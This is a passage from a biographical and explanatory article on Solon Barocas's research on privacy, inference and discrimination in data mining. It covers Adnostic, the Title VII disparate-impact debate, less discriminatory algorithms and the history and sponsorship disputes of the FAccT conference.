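# Solon Barocas: career and collaborations from NYU to Microsoft Research and Cornell

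## Doctoral work at New York University with Helen Nissenbaum

Solon Barocas studies ethical and policy questions in artificial intelligence, chiefly fairness in machine learning, accountability for automated decisions, and how computers' inferences from data affect privacy. He is a Principal Researcher at Microsoft Research in New York City and an adjunct associate professor of information science at Cornell University, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Solon Barocas*. He trained in media studies rather than in computer science or law, and much of his work brings technical detail about data analysis to debates on law, policy and philosophy.

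Machine learning lets a computer make predictions without anyone writing out the rules by hand. For example, a lender might have records of ten thousand past borrowers, including who repaid. A learning program searches the records for patterns that go with repayment, such as a steady income, and turns them into a formula. The lender then uses the formula to predict whether new applicants will repay. Barocas's early papers mostly call this data mining, and often speak of "big data", meaning very large collections of records. The predictions are only guesses, but they can be about something a person never told anyone, and that possibility recurs in most of what he wrote at New York University (NYU).

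Barocas took a BA in international relations and in modern culture and media at Brown University, and an MSc in international relations at the London School of Economics. He was then a doctoral student in NYU's Department of Media, Culture, and Communication, according to *Solon Barocas*, a profile from his student years by the Intel Science & Technology Center for Social Computing. He was also a student fellow of the Information Law Institute at NYU's law school. In a 2014 interview with the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, he said he had worked on the indirect effects of big data since his master's in 2004.

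Helen Nissenbaum, a professor in the same department and in computer science, directed the institute. Her theory of privacy, contextual integrity, holds that information should flow in ways that fit the setting it comes from, whereas many people think of privacy as secrecy or as control over information about oneself. For example, nobody objects when a doctor tells a specialist about a patient's illness, but the doctor should not tell the patient's employer. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) applied the theory to the web, arguing that norms particular to each context should limit what websites collect, with whom they share it and on what conditions.

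NYU Steinhardt, the school that houses the department, lists Barocas's dissertation as *Data Mining: Ethics, Ethos, Episteme*. *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (Barocas and Nissenbaum, 2014) dates it to 2014 and gives the last three words of the title in a different order. The school's listing names neither a supervisor nor a committee, so Nissenbaum's formal role is uncertain. But she ran the institute where he held his fellowship, and the two wrote five papers together between 2009 and 2014, some with other co-authors. They also sat on the same organising committee for a conference in 2013.

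### Adnostic

In 2009, American regulators and consumer groups were arguing over online behavioural advertising, the practice of tracking people across websites to infer their interests and choose advertisements to match. Intermediaries called ad-networks supply advertisements to many websites. When someone opens a page on one of those sites, their browser contacts the ad-network, which recognises the browser, usually by a cookie (a small identifying file), and adds the page to its record. Google's network could follow users across 91,000 domains.

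In *Adnostic*, Toubiana, Narayanan and colleagues (2010) set out to show that targeting did not require this surveillance, contrary to the assumption in the debate. Vincent Toubiana, Nissenbaum and Barocas were at NYU, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Dan Boneh were at Stanford. They built their system as a Firefox extension.

The extension builds the profile on the user's computer. It takes keywords from the title, description and address of every page the user visits and matches them to about 600 interest categories from Google's advertising system. For the matching, the team collected 1.25 million entries from the bookmarking site delicious.com, where users label pages with tags, and calculated how often each common tag appears alongside each word in the category names. Pages count for more if the user visits them often or stays on them for long.

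When the user then opens a newspaper's page, the ad-network sends a batch of perhaps 20 advertisements, chosen to suit the page and the advertisers' bids. Each has a topic label. The browser shows the one closest to the profile and hides the rest. Because the browser downloads all of them, the ad-network cannot tell from the traffic which one appeared.

Advertisers often pay each time someone sees an advertisement, so the ad-network has to charge the right advertiser without knowing what the browser showed. The team used additively homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone who has two encrypted numbers, E(x) and E(y), produce E(x + y) without decrypting either. The ad-network keeps an encrypted counter for every advertisement, starting at E(0). If the browser has shown the second advertisement in the batch, it forms the list (0, 1, 0, …, 0), encrypts each entry separately and sends the result.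 The ad-network can't tell an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1. It multiplies every entry by c, the price of one showing, and adds each product to the matching counter. This raises the second advertisement's counter by c and leaves the others unchanged, but the ad-network can't see which one rose. At the end of the billing period, an outside party that holds the key decrypts the totals, and the ad-network bills the advertisers.

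A browser could run up false charges by sending a list full of ones. To prevent this, the browser attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the ad-network that each entry is 0 or 1 and that the entries add up to 1, without revealing anything else. The proofs for a batch of 30 take up about nine kilobytes.

Toubiana and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in the design. The ad-network still receives clicks, because it needs them to detect fraud and because advertisers, who see the clicks anyway, would probably pass them on. A dishonest advertiser could label an advertisement "wrist watches" but use it to offer five dollars, and anyone who clicked would reveal an interest in watches. If an advertisement is sent to only one person in a month, a count above zero reveals that the person was shown it, so the outside party has to round the totals or add a little noise. The software also cannot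 stop an ad-network from offering Adnostic while tracking people as before, which the team expected contracts to prevent. This is a large concession, because the system's privacy then depends on the good conduct of the companies whose knowledge it is supposed to limit.

The tests measured speed. On a page with thirteen advertisements and batches of ten, Firefox had to open 130 connections when its settings allowed 30 at a time, and the page loaded more slowly. The three other test sites slowed little. The team left to further research whether a browser could pick advertisements as well as a tracking company. Others have kept working on the problem. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) lists Adnostic with more than a dozen other proposals. It also raises an open question related to the one-person problem: how much advertisers can learn about sensitive audiences from their campaign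 statistics.

### Notice, consent and anonymity

Even if Adnostic worked perfectly, users would still see advertisements that a program had chosen by drawing inferences about them. *On Notice* (Barocas and Nissenbaum, 2009), a paper from the same project, had already distinguished tracking, which collects the data, from targeting, which uses the data on a person. Removing names from the records eases a worry about tracking but does little about targeting. The usual request for consent is also flawed, because it leaves unclear whether the user is agreeing to tracking, targeting or both.

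They also doubted that anyone could write an adequate notice for this business. A website has one privacy policy and the ad networks behind it have others. Any of these policies may change with little warning, and new companies keep joining the chain. They concluded that even an opt-in rule, which makes companies wait for the user's consent, would lack legitimacy. They later described a "transparency paradox", in which a notice simple enough to understand omits the details that matter, while one that includes them is too hard for even sophisticated readers to understand.

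In 2014 Barocas and Nissenbaum made a stronger claim against consent, in their chapter and in a short version for computer scientists, *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*. They argued that even perfect notices and perfect anonymity would fail, because companies can use data from the people who agree to infer what everyone else has declined to reveal. They called this the tyranny of the minority. Their main example was the American retailer Target. Its analysts looked at the past purchases of women on its baby-shower registry, found habits that set them apart from other customers, and searched for the same habits in everyone else's records.

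Suppose a shop has 100,000 customers, of whom 3,000 are pregnant. One thousand of them join the registry, and the other 2,000 don't tell the shop they are pregnant. The shop finds that 600 of the registrants, or 60 percent, bought a certain combination of ordinary goods, compared with roughly 2 percent of its other customers. It then lists everyone outside the registry who bought that combination. If the 2,000 pregnant customers who didn't register shop as the registrants do, the list includes 1,200 of them. If 1 percent of the 97,000 customers who are not pregnant also bought the combination, the list includes 970 of them too. A customer on the list then has about a 55 percent chance of being pregnant, compared with 2 percent for a customer picked at random from outside the registry.

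If one registrant changes her mind and leaves, the shop has 999 examples instead of 1,000, and the rule stays the same. Even if half of them left, 500 would probably be enough. The 1,200 women never agreed to reveal anything, and neither they nor the 970 whom the shop has wrongly marked as pregnant can undo the inference by refusing again.

Barocas and Nissenbaum cite a study of online social networks by Alan Mislove and colleagues, who could infer several attributes across the network when as few as 20 percent of users revealed theirs. That figure does not carry over to shopping, because the study used friendships between users, which Target did not need. According to their chapter, such inferences depend on how well the people who disclose a fact represent everyone else. A small representative group may serve a company better than a large unrepresentative one.

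Anonymity fails for a similar reason. A company that promises anonymous records usually means that they leave out names and social security numbers. It still gives each browser or account a lasting identifier, adds to the record linked to it, and uses that record to decide what the person will see. Someone once needed a name to connect a person with a medical file, but a company may now be able to infer the illness from easily observed facts.

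Many defenders of consent would respond with clearer notices and better statistical methods. *Beyond Notice and Choice* accepts the criticisms of present-day notices as conclusive, but it raises the more interesting objection that the critiques are "entirely negative" and offer no other way to obtain free and informed consent. The paper holds that privacy is the ability to determine for yourself when and how others collect and use your information, which requires a broad power to give or withhold such consent.

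Refusing would matter again if the invented shop had to ask permission before logging any purchases, because it could not check the refuser against its rule. But a customer who agrees to a record of her groceries cannot know that the record could also let the shop infer whether she is pregnant, and the shop may not know this either until it has run the analysis.

Barocas and Nissenbaum take their own alternative from medicine. They follow the philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill, who treat consent as a limited waiver. A patient who joins a drug trial gives up certain protections for one purpose and a limited time, and keeps all the others. Reviewers have already judged whether the trial is acceptable to offer. Online, by contrast, consent or anonymity makes virtually any practice permissible. Barocas and Nissenbaum want companies to have obligations that hold regardless of what users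 have agreed to, and to seek consent only for justified departures from them. This only partly answers the charge of negativity, because they leave others to work out what the obligations should be.

Later writers have considered what should supplement consent or remain without it. *Murky Consent* (2024) proposes accepting that privacy consent is largely a fiction and attaching legal duties to it. In *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, Susser (2019) argues that privacy notices are valuable even if consent frameworks are not.

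### The dissertation

The dissertation deals with inference too, from the perspective of the person it concerns. In the abstract published by NYU Steinhardt, Barocas proposes that people experience an inference as a violation of privacy when they could not have anticipated it, because their own reasoning would not have led from what they did to what the company concluded. He also writes that the records used to make inferences reflect earlier ideas about what was worth capturing, and that a push for higher accuracy can entrench testing methods that miss some of the bias and error in a project.

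The last part of the argument concerns fairness. An employer who may not consider race can delete it from the data, but race may already have affected the schooling and work history that remain. Barocas argues more generally that the forbidden attribute influences which relevant qualities people acquire, so a decision that uses only those qualities still reproduces the inequality.

Barocas had described a version of the dilemma in his 2012 talk *Hazarding A Guess* at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. He said that removing features that are informative but illegal to use makes a model less accurate, while correcting for hidden discrimination requires collecting the information that is off limits. This line of work led to *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), which he wrote with the lawyer Andrew Selbst.

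### Governing Algorithms

On 16 and 17 May 2013, NYU's law school held the conference Governing Algorithms, which Barocas organised with Nissenbaum, Sophie Hood and Malte Ziewitz, a postdoctoral fellow at NYU. People by then credited algorithms with controlling everything from financial trades to news media, and Ziewitz (2013) asked in the announcement *Governing Algorithms* what exactly algorithms governed.

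The main speakers on the second day each responded in writing to a "provocation piece". *Governing Algorithms* (Barocas, Hood and Ziewitz, 2013) described algorithms as something of a modern myth and set out "to trouble the coherence of the algorithm as an analytical category". In other words, it doubted that the word refers to one kind of thing that a scholar could usefully study. The Target case somewhat supports this doubt. The pregnancy score depended on a registry, purchase records and a marketing department with a use for the answer, as well as on a calculation, and someone who examined only the calculation would miss most of what happened.

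NYU Law reported the following month that several speakers had divided up the subject in their own ways. Lucas Introna of Lancaster University distinguished an algorithm's code from what the code does when it runs, and Martha Poon of the London School of Economics sorted commercial algorithms into categories. Moritz Hardt, an IBM researcher who later became Barocas's co-author, responded to a paper on algorithms in finance by discussing how computer scientists might account for fairness when they design algorithms.

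## Princeton, Andrew Selbst and the law of discrimination

Barocas moved from NYU to a two-year postdoctoral post at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), which the computer science department and the public policy school run together. He was there by June 2014 and still on 1 July 2015, when he testified before the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination.

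The best-known work of these years, *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, grew out of a conversation on a New York street. Andrew Selbst had designed circuits as an electrical engineer before law school, and he had held a privacy fellowship at the same NYU institute as Barocas. Barocas told Selbst that, while working on his dissertation, he had found ways discrimination could enter data analysis without anyone intending it. Selbst told the IAPP that he "just said, 'I think this breaks anti-discrimination law.'"

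Their draft won one of the two IAPP prizes at the 2014 Privacy Law Scholars Conference. Barocas and Selbst were then unsure how pessimistic to be, and Selbst said they would not know until they had finished. They posted the paper online that August, and the *California Law Review* published it in 2016.

James Grimmelmann reviewed the draft in November 2014 for Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars recommend new work. He saw it as bringing together a philosophically careful and critical NYU school led by Nissenbaum and a Princeton school around the computer scientist Ed Felten, committed to technical rigour and problem-solving. This describes the article well, though its technical side predates Barocas's time at Princeton, since he had already studied computer scientists' work on non-discriminatory models for his dissertation.

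### How data mining can discriminate

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A worker can sue for disparate treatment, which usually means proving that the employer intended to discriminate. She can also sue for disparate impact without proving intent, by showing that a practice harms her group more than others. Barocas and Selbst wrote mainly about disparate impact because they expected most discrimination by data mining to be unintentional.

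Critics were already calling data mining discriminatory, but they meant many different things by it. Barocas sorted through their comments in a workshop paper, *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination*, and found "an enormous diversity of wrongs". With Selbst, he described four ways data mining can discriminate unintentionally and a fifth that is deliberate. They summarised these for the EEOC in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015).

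The trouble can start before the program processes any data. An employer who wants to find "good" employees has to define "good" as something measurable, such as sales or time in the job. Suppose a shop chooses time in the job, and women there leave earlier than men because its shifts clash with school hours. A program that predicts long tenure will then tend to rank men higher, while one that predicts sales per hour might not. Because no single definition is the correct one, Barocas and Selbst saw an opportunity for employers to try several that serve the same goal and compare their effects.

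The program then learns from past examples, which prejudice may have shaped. Grimmelmann retells the case of St George's Hospital, which trained a program to copy its staff's assessments of medical school applicants. The program matched the staff 90 to 95 percent of the time, and since the staff's decisions had been racist and sexist, so were the program's. The problem is harder when the assessments are honest. If a hostile workplace has made some employees perform worse, accurate records of their performance still reflect the effects of that hostility.

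The examples may also be unrepresentative. An employer who has rarely hired older people has few records of older people doing well. If the successful older employees have different backgrounds from the successful younger ones, the program will mostly learn to look for the younger employees' backgrounds.

Even with representative examples, the data may lack the detail needed to judge some people accurately. Many employers rely on the reputation of an applicant's university, which is free to check but is a weak indicator of skill. Members of some protected groups attend the favoured universities at lower rates, so the employer overlooks more of their able candidates. Better data could help but costs money. At the EEOC hearing, Barocas asked whether protected groups should get less accurate assessments simply because accurate ones cost more (transcript, *Meeting of July 1, 2015*, 2015).

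The fourth route is the use of proxies, permitted pieces of information that largely reveal a forbidden one. A program that is not given an applicant's race may still use a home address closely linked to it. The other routes involve a defect in the data or a questionable choice of target, but a proxy can cause a disparity even in a model that works exactly as the employer hoped.

Finally, a prejudiced employer could deliberately search for obscure proxies to hide discrimination, which Barocas and Selbst call masking. Other commentators had worried about this most, but Barocas and Selbst thought it less urgent, because discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer would gain little from such an expensive way to hide it.

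### Why an accurate model tends to survive in court

A disparate impact case has three steps. The worker first shows that a practice has a disproportionate effect on a protected group. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its purpose with less discriminatory effect.

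The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the Supreme Court held that a company could not require a high school diploma or a passing score on a written test unless these requirements had a demonstrable relationship to success in the job. The ruling worked against arbitrary requirements, but data mining is designed to find relationships of that kind.

In their testimony, Barocas and Selbst used the example of commuting distance. Suppose a call centre's records show that 80 percent of employees who live within five miles stay for at least a year, compared with 60 percent of those who live farther away. The centre decides to hire only people who live within that distance. One hundred white people and 100 Black people apply. Housing in the city is segregated, so 70 of the white applicants live close enough but only 35 of the Black applicants do.

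A rejected Black applicant can easily complete the first step. Federal guidelines treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact, and here the rate is half of the highest group's. At the second step, the employer uses its records to show that losing staff is expensive and that distance predicts who leaves. At the third step, the obvious alternative is to ignore distance, but then about 70 percent of new employees would stay for a year instead of 80 percent. The employer can argue that this alternative serves its purpose less well, and it probably wins.

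If Black and white people who live at the same distance are equally likely to stay, the rule has turned away 57 people who would have stayed, 39 of them Black and 18 white. A court doesn't have to consider those numbers if it asks only whether distance predicts turnover.

The example has a real counterpart. Evolv, a company that made software for employers with high turnover, found that distance from work was one of the best predictors of who would leave. It knew that distance could be closely correlated with race, so it left distance out. Other companies used it. Barocas and Selbst pointed out that there is no obvious way to decide how closely a factor must track race before it becomes worrying, or how relevant it must be to justify using it anyway.

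Swisher tries to put a number on the first of these in a 2026 essay, *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, which proposes a test based on mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reveals about another. A model would be presumptively discriminatory if its classifications revealed more than a set amount about a protected characteristic. The call centre's decisions reveal about 0.09 bits about an applicant's race, out of a possible 1 bit, so the threshold would have to be very low to catch a rule that halves Black applicants' chances. Because the test measures only the link with race, it does not show when a relevant factor is worth using.

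Barocas and Selbst called accurate models built on proxies "too good" for the doctrine to handle easily. Models that are "not good enough", because they were trained on tainted or skewed examples, should be easier to challenge, since fixing the model is an obvious alternative practice. But workers still have trouble challenging them. If managers have always underrated disabled employees, a model that reproduces their ratings will pass a standard test of accuracy, because the test compares its predictions with those same ratings. Many employers also buy their software from a vendor and cannot alter it, so it is hard to argue that they refused to use a better version.

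A court could be much stricter at the second step and allow only tests that measure a true minimum requirement for the job. Barocas and Selbst thought this would stop faulty models but would also "all but halt" the use of data mining, which they did not want. Barocas told the commissioners that the technology could be a force for civil rights and that it would be a pity if uncertainty kept employers from using it.

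Barocas and Selbst concluded that Title VII, as it stood, "would appear to bless" data mining even where its correlations reflect past prejudice. They doubted that a technical fix would be enough, partly because there is no obvious way to remove the effects of past discrimination from historical records. An employer could instead adjust the model's results, but this raises an old dispute about the purpose of discrimination law. A race-conscious correction is suspect under the anticlassification view, which holds that the law should stop employers from treating people differently by race. Others hold the antisubordination view that the law should end the inferior position of certain groups, in which case the correction may be required.

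Some remedies lie outside the model. A prediction that someone will leave is based on the job as it is, which an employer can change. Barocas and Selbst suggested offering more training and making workplaces more family-friendly. Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, later applied the same idea to commuting. An employer who learns that employees who live far away tend to quit could offer flexible hours or public transport passes.

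### Kim's reading of Title VII

Kim (2017), in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, disagreed that Title VII permits such models. She accepted that a mechanical application of disparate impact doctrine would fail, but she blamed the doctrine more than the statute. Section 703(a)(2) of Title VII makes it unlawful to "limit, segregate, or classify" workers in any way that would tend to deprive them of opportunities because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. A program that scores applicants classifies them, so Kim argued that the section directly forbids what she called classification bias, the use of classification schemes to sort or score workers in ways that worsen inequality based on those characteristics.

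Kim's main target was the second step of the usual case. The early cases concerned written tests, which psychologists had designed to measure particular abilities, so a court could ask whether a test measured what the job required. A data mining program starts with no theory about the job and keeps whatever correlates with success. If "job related" means only "statistically correlated", Kim wrote, then any reasonably constructed model passes. She would require the employer to show that its model is statistically valid and "substantively meaningful", and that the data behind it are accurate and representative, so that the worker would no longer have to find the flaw. She would also let employers keep data on race and sex, because they need it to detect bias, and would give them a defence if the selection process as a whole produces no discriminatory result.

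This would help most against strange correlations, such as a link between job performance and the pages a person likes on Facebook. It might help less with commuting, because a long journey is a plausible reason to leave a job, and the call centre could offer that explanation along with the statistic. An accurate model with a sensible explanation is still the hardest case, and Kim's reading doesn't clearly resolve it. She also recognised that strict liability rules might discourage employers from checking their models for bias, or from using models at all.

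*Incomprehensible Discrimination* takes up the same hard case through an invented judgment by the Supreme Court of Zootopia. It is, by its own account, perhaps slightly more optimistic than Barocas and Selbst. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, recommending Barocas and Selbst's article for a collection on algorithms at work, calls it "the classic starting point for debates about algorithmic bias".

### The Federal Trade Commission

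Selbst and Barocas looked for a way around these obstacles in *Unfair Artificial Intelligence*, which they posted in 2022. They turned to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Most discrimination laws apply to whoever makes the decision, such as an employer or a landlord. They do not cover a vendor that sells biased software to employers, or a consumer product that works less well for some groups than for others. Selbst and Barocas argued that the FTC could act against both under its existing powers and build up its approach case by case, as it had done with companies that failed to protect customers' data.

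This addresses the point in their testimony about employers who cannot alter the software they buy, because the FTC could act against the vendor. It also avoids some of the difficulty workers have in gathering evidence, since the agency can demand documents before it brings a case. But only the FTC can enforce this part of its law, so if its commissioners have no interest in discrimination, people harmed by the software cannot sue under it themselves.

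### Less discriminatory algorithms

Barocas and Kim later worked together on the third step of a disparate impact case. In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), they and their co-authors, led by the computer scientist Emily Black, began from a finding called model multiplicity, which is that most prediction problems have many models that perform equally well but make different predictions about particular people. Some of these models have smaller gaps between groups than others. A less discriminatory algorithm serves the employer's purpose about as well as the model in use, with a smaller gap. The researchers argued that one almost always exists, but that developers are unlikely to find it unless they look.

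For the call centre, such a model might drop distance and use previous jobs and preferred shifts. If 80 percent of the people it selected stayed for a year and its selection rates were closer together, the employer could no longer claim to need the distance rule. But the rejected applicant has neither the company's records nor the means to build rival models. The paper therefore proposes moving part of the burden to the second step, so that an employer could not call its model necessary until it had made a reasonable search for a less discriminatory one. It also calls for the same duty for lenders and landlords, and in new rules for algorithms.

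In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, an accurate model could survive a discrimination claim. Under this argument, accuracy alone would no longer be enough, because another model might be just as accurate and exclude fewer people. The argument does not settle cases in which the best available models all have a large gap between groups.

Barocas examined that case and others with the computer scientists Benjamin Laufer and Manish Raghavan in a 2024 paper on the limits of the search. One arithmetical limit is that no model can be perfectly accurate and also select two groups at the same rate if the groups differ in the share of applicants who would do the job well. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in one group would do the job well, and 30 of 100 in another. A perfect model selects exactly those people, so its selection rates differ by 20 percentage points. Any model that selects the two groups at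 the same rate must make at least 20 mistakes among the 200 applicants, which caps its accuracy at 90 percent.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas proved three other results. One can nearly always find a less discriminatory model for a fixed set of past cases, but it is much harder to know that the model will do better on new ones. The search is also NP-hard, which means no known method solves every instance efficiently. And a definition based only on the needs of the business can lead to a model that leaves consumers worse off, including those in the disadvantaged group. For example, a lender might narrow its gap by approving more people who then default.

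A company could cite these results in its defence, but the paper pairs each of them with a more encouraging one. In practice, methods that need little computation often find models with smaller gaps. The NP-hardness result in particular gives a company little excuse, since the proposed duty would require only a reasonable search, not the best possible model.

In a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a machine learning conference, Barocas, Raghavan and their co-authors treat the question of whether a search has been reasonable as a question of when to stop. Each time a developer retrains a model, random variation in the training produces a slightly different one. Their method calculates an upper limit, which holds with high probability, on how much more the developer could gain by continuing. When that limit is small enough, the developer can stop and show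 the calculation to a court. The guarantee covers only models that the same training process could produce, so a developer who has chosen a bad target or skewed examples could meet this standard without considering changes to either.

Such evidence matters only if someone brings a case. In an April 2025 executive order, the president told federal agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority, and the EEOC moved that year to close pending charges based only on disparate impact. But workers can still sue on their own, because Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

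Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and every one rejected him, sometimes at two in the morning. Mobley, who is Black, over forty and disabled, sued Workday, alleging that its software systematically filtered out people like him. The court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, but Swisher reports that his disparate impact claims were still pending in 2026.

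## The fairness conference, the textbook and the Cornell faculty post

In 2014, while *Big Data's Disparate Impact* was still a draft, Barocas and Moritz Hardt, then at IBM's Almaden research centre, organised a one-day workshop to raise the problem of discriminatory models with the people who build them. The workshop, called Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML), took place in Montreal on 12 December as part of NIPS, a leading machine learning conference now known as NeurIPS.

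Both men had taken part in the Governing Algorithms conference at NYU the year before. They may have met there, but Hardt's blog post on the conference, *Occupy algorithms*, doesn't mention Barocas. In the post, Hardt discusses an argument he took from the event, that lenders have to keep credit scoring secret because people would otherwise manipulate their scores. He thought this claim by lenders was reasonable and gave his own example. The number of books in a family's home may predict how well a child does at school, but if a school admitted pupils on that basis, parents would simply buy books. He wondered whether anyone could design a learning program that was provably robust to such manipulation.

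According to the NIPS (2014) workshop book, the workshop's organisers raised a version of that problem by asking whether a model could stay accurate once the public knew which signals it relied on. They also asked what a meaningful formal definition of fairness would be, how to remove discriminatory bias without losing accuracy, and how to test whether an existing model complies with a policy. They presented the workshop as a response to a White House report on big data from earlier that year, which had called for more "technical expertise to stop discrimination".

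The mathematician Cathy O'Neil spoke on the closing panel and described the day in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a post on her blog mathbabe. Michael Tschantz reported an experiment, run with Anupam Datta, on fake web users who differed only in gender. Google showed the "men" far more advertisements for coaching towards jobs that paid over $200,000, though the advertisers may have been responsible. Sorelle Friedler presented a method that ranks people only against others in their own group. O'Neil called this essentially affirmative action and considered that a point in its favour. Ed Felten and Joshua Kroll proposed encrypted records that would let an organisation prove it had applied the same algorithm to everyone, although the algorithm might still be unfair. David Robinson and Harlan Yu described their work with civil rights groups. Felten, Kroll,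 Robinson and Yu later wrote an article on accountable algorithms with Barocas and others.

### From FAT/ML to FAccT

The workshop continued at other machine learning conferences, and in February 2018 it grew into a conference of its own, FAT* (now called FAccT), at NYU's law school, with Barocas as general chair. The asterisk stood for any field that might follow "fairness, accountability and transparency in". According to the conference's press release, more than 450 people were expected to attend, and the program had 17 papers and six tutorials. One of the two best papers calculated how much accuracy a model loses when it has to be fair. The other studied a child protection hotline in Pennsylvania that used risk predictions.

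In 2019 the conference affiliated with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, and in early 2020 it took the name FAccT. It returned to Montreal in June 2026. That year's conference received a record 985 submissions, 21 percent more than the year before, and accepted 325.

Critics found the first conference narrow. Sebastian Benthall, a researcher at NYU, attended it and wrote about a "mathematization of ethics" (Benthall, in *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018*). He admired many of the papers but thought well-intentioned people were looking for technical fixes to social and economic problems. Few papers criticised large technology companies directly, and many dealt with software used by local governments. He also described a dispute over a study that had found commercial facial recognition less accurate for darker-skinned women.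 The researchers were proud that some of the companies had since improved their software, but some in the audience found it hard to celebrate making surveillance technology more accurate.

The organisers responded to such complaints in 2020 by adding separate tracks for law and for the social sciences and humanities, as an attendee noted in *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020* (2020). They also added sessions called CRAFT for criticism of the field. The same year Barocas and several Cornell colleagues presented *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2019), which responded to the criticism that computer scientists were intervening in the wrong place. They argued that technical work can help even when it doesn't solve the problem. For instance, an institution has to spell out what it wants from a decision in order to write a program, and other people can then object to those aims. A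 proof that no algorithm can meet a certain demand may also persuade people to stop looking for one.

*Four Years of FAccT* (2022), by Benjamin Laufer and colleagues, still reported complaints about narrowness. Some in the community called for less work on mathematical definitions of fairness and more on problems such as AI governance. The 2026 programme looks different, with evaluation as its largest category (115 papers), 30 papers mainly about law and policy, and 40 mainly about power and practice.

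### The dispute over company money

Google, Facebook, the MacArthur Foundation and others helped pay for the 2018 conference. According to *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), which compares technology companies' funding of research with the tobacco industry's, Google sponsored all of the first three conferences, and Microsoft and Facebook each sponsored two of them.

In March 2021 the conference's organisers suspended Google's sponsorship after the company dismissed two leading AI ethics researchers. Michael Ekstrand, one of the organisers, told Times Higher Education that the executive committee had "concluded it was in the best interests of the community". But the conference still took money that year from DeepMind, which shares a parent company with Google, as Princeton CITP's *Recommendations for introducing greater safeguards and transparency into CS conference funding* pointed out.

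The most detailed criticism came from Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in a paper at the conference itself, *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*. They objected that the companies responsible for some of the worst problems paid many organisers' salaries. They drew on medicine, where reviews have found that trials funded by drug companies favour the sponsor's product more often than other trials do, even when the methods are rigorous. Their main example was an audit of Pymetrics, a company that sells software for screening job applicants, which the conference had published in 2021. Pymetrics let researchers at Northeastern University examine its source code, but it also funded them, set the audit's criteria and supplied four of the audit paper's eight authors.

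The executive committee had meanwhile commissioned Barocas and Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar in Brussels and Nijmegen, to review its sponsorship policy. Barocas had helped raise money for the conference as a sponsorship chair in 2019, and by the time of the review he was at Microsoft, whose employees held seven of the 72 seats on the steering committee. He and Hildebrandt acknowledged in the review that "Solon is himself conflicted."

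In *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review*, Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023) published the conference's accounts for 2022. Sponsors had given $365,000, 71 percent of it from companies. The venue, streaming and other essentials cost $386,500, and registration fees brought in only $187,000. Without sponsors, the conference would have been almost $200,000 short before paying for anyone's travel. The steering committee had voted that year to reject sponsorship from Google and Meta, but DeepMind gave $75,000. Barocas and Hildebrandt conceded that the committee might be rejecting only companies with recent bad publicity.

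They still advised against refusing company money altogether. Foundations often invest in the same companies, they wrote, and a largely academic conference should hesitate to compete for grants with civil society groups that have fewer funding options. They also described sponsorship as a kind of tax on the companies that contribute most to the problems under discussion. This argument is weak, since sponsorship is voluntary and gives companies publicity and contact with possible recruits.

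They made 22 recommendations, including that no sponsor should provide more than 20 percent of the sponsorship money, that the conference should publish what each sponsor gave, and that committee members should not vote on sponsors that employ or fund them. They also wanted quotas for each kind of funder, ideally with industry providing less than the others.

The by-laws of FAccT (2023) incorporated part of this in October. Sponsorship chairs must now aim for the 20 percent limit, steering committee members must disclose their funding, and the executive committee cannot appoint a second member from a for-profit company. The amendments left out the voting rule and a quota for industry. The 20 percent limit does little on its own. In 2022 the four largest sponsors, DeepMind, Sony AI, Amazon and the foundation Luminate, each gave 20.5 percent, and five companies could each give 20 percent and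 still meet the limit. The review covered only sponsorship of the conference, so it did not resolve the problem with the Pymetrics audit, which was a company's influence over a study of its own product.

The current *Sponsorship Policy* gives sponsors no say over papers, speakers or how the conference spends their money. In *Taking Stock at FAccT*, Dudy, Simson and Long (2026) had 128 participants vote on statements about the conference and found no consensus on company funding. But only 3 percent agreed with reducing the conference's reliance on sponsors by ending financial support for attendees, and 72 percent disagreed.

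### Data & Society

During these years Barocas was also an affiliate of Data & Society, a New York research institute founded by the Microsoft researcher danah boyd. The institute ran a Council for Big Data, Ethics, and Society with funding from the US National Science Foundation. The council's *Members* page lists 20 people, including Barocas, Nissenbaum, Felten and Arvind Narayanan, who had worked on Adnostic. In 2017 Barocas and twelve other members and staff published ten rules for responsible research with big data. The first rule is to remember that data are about people and can do harm.

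He also began working with Karen Levy, a sociologist and lawyer who was then a fellow at the institute. In 2016 they wrote about what they called refractive surveillance, in which watching one group of people affects another. For example, a shop that tracks its customers can predict when it will be busy and call staff in at short notice or send them home early. Barocas and Nissenbaum had already argued that data about people who consent can expose people who don't. The shop's staff are in a similar position, because a customer's consent to tracking doesn't protect them.

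The same year, Barocas, Levy and others studied how Uber passengers rate drivers. US law forbids an employer to dismiss workers because of their race, but it does not stop a passenger from giving a driver a low rating for that reason. If Uber then drops drivers with low ratings, it may be acting on passengers' prejudice, even if no one at the company shares it.

### Cornell and the study of hiring software

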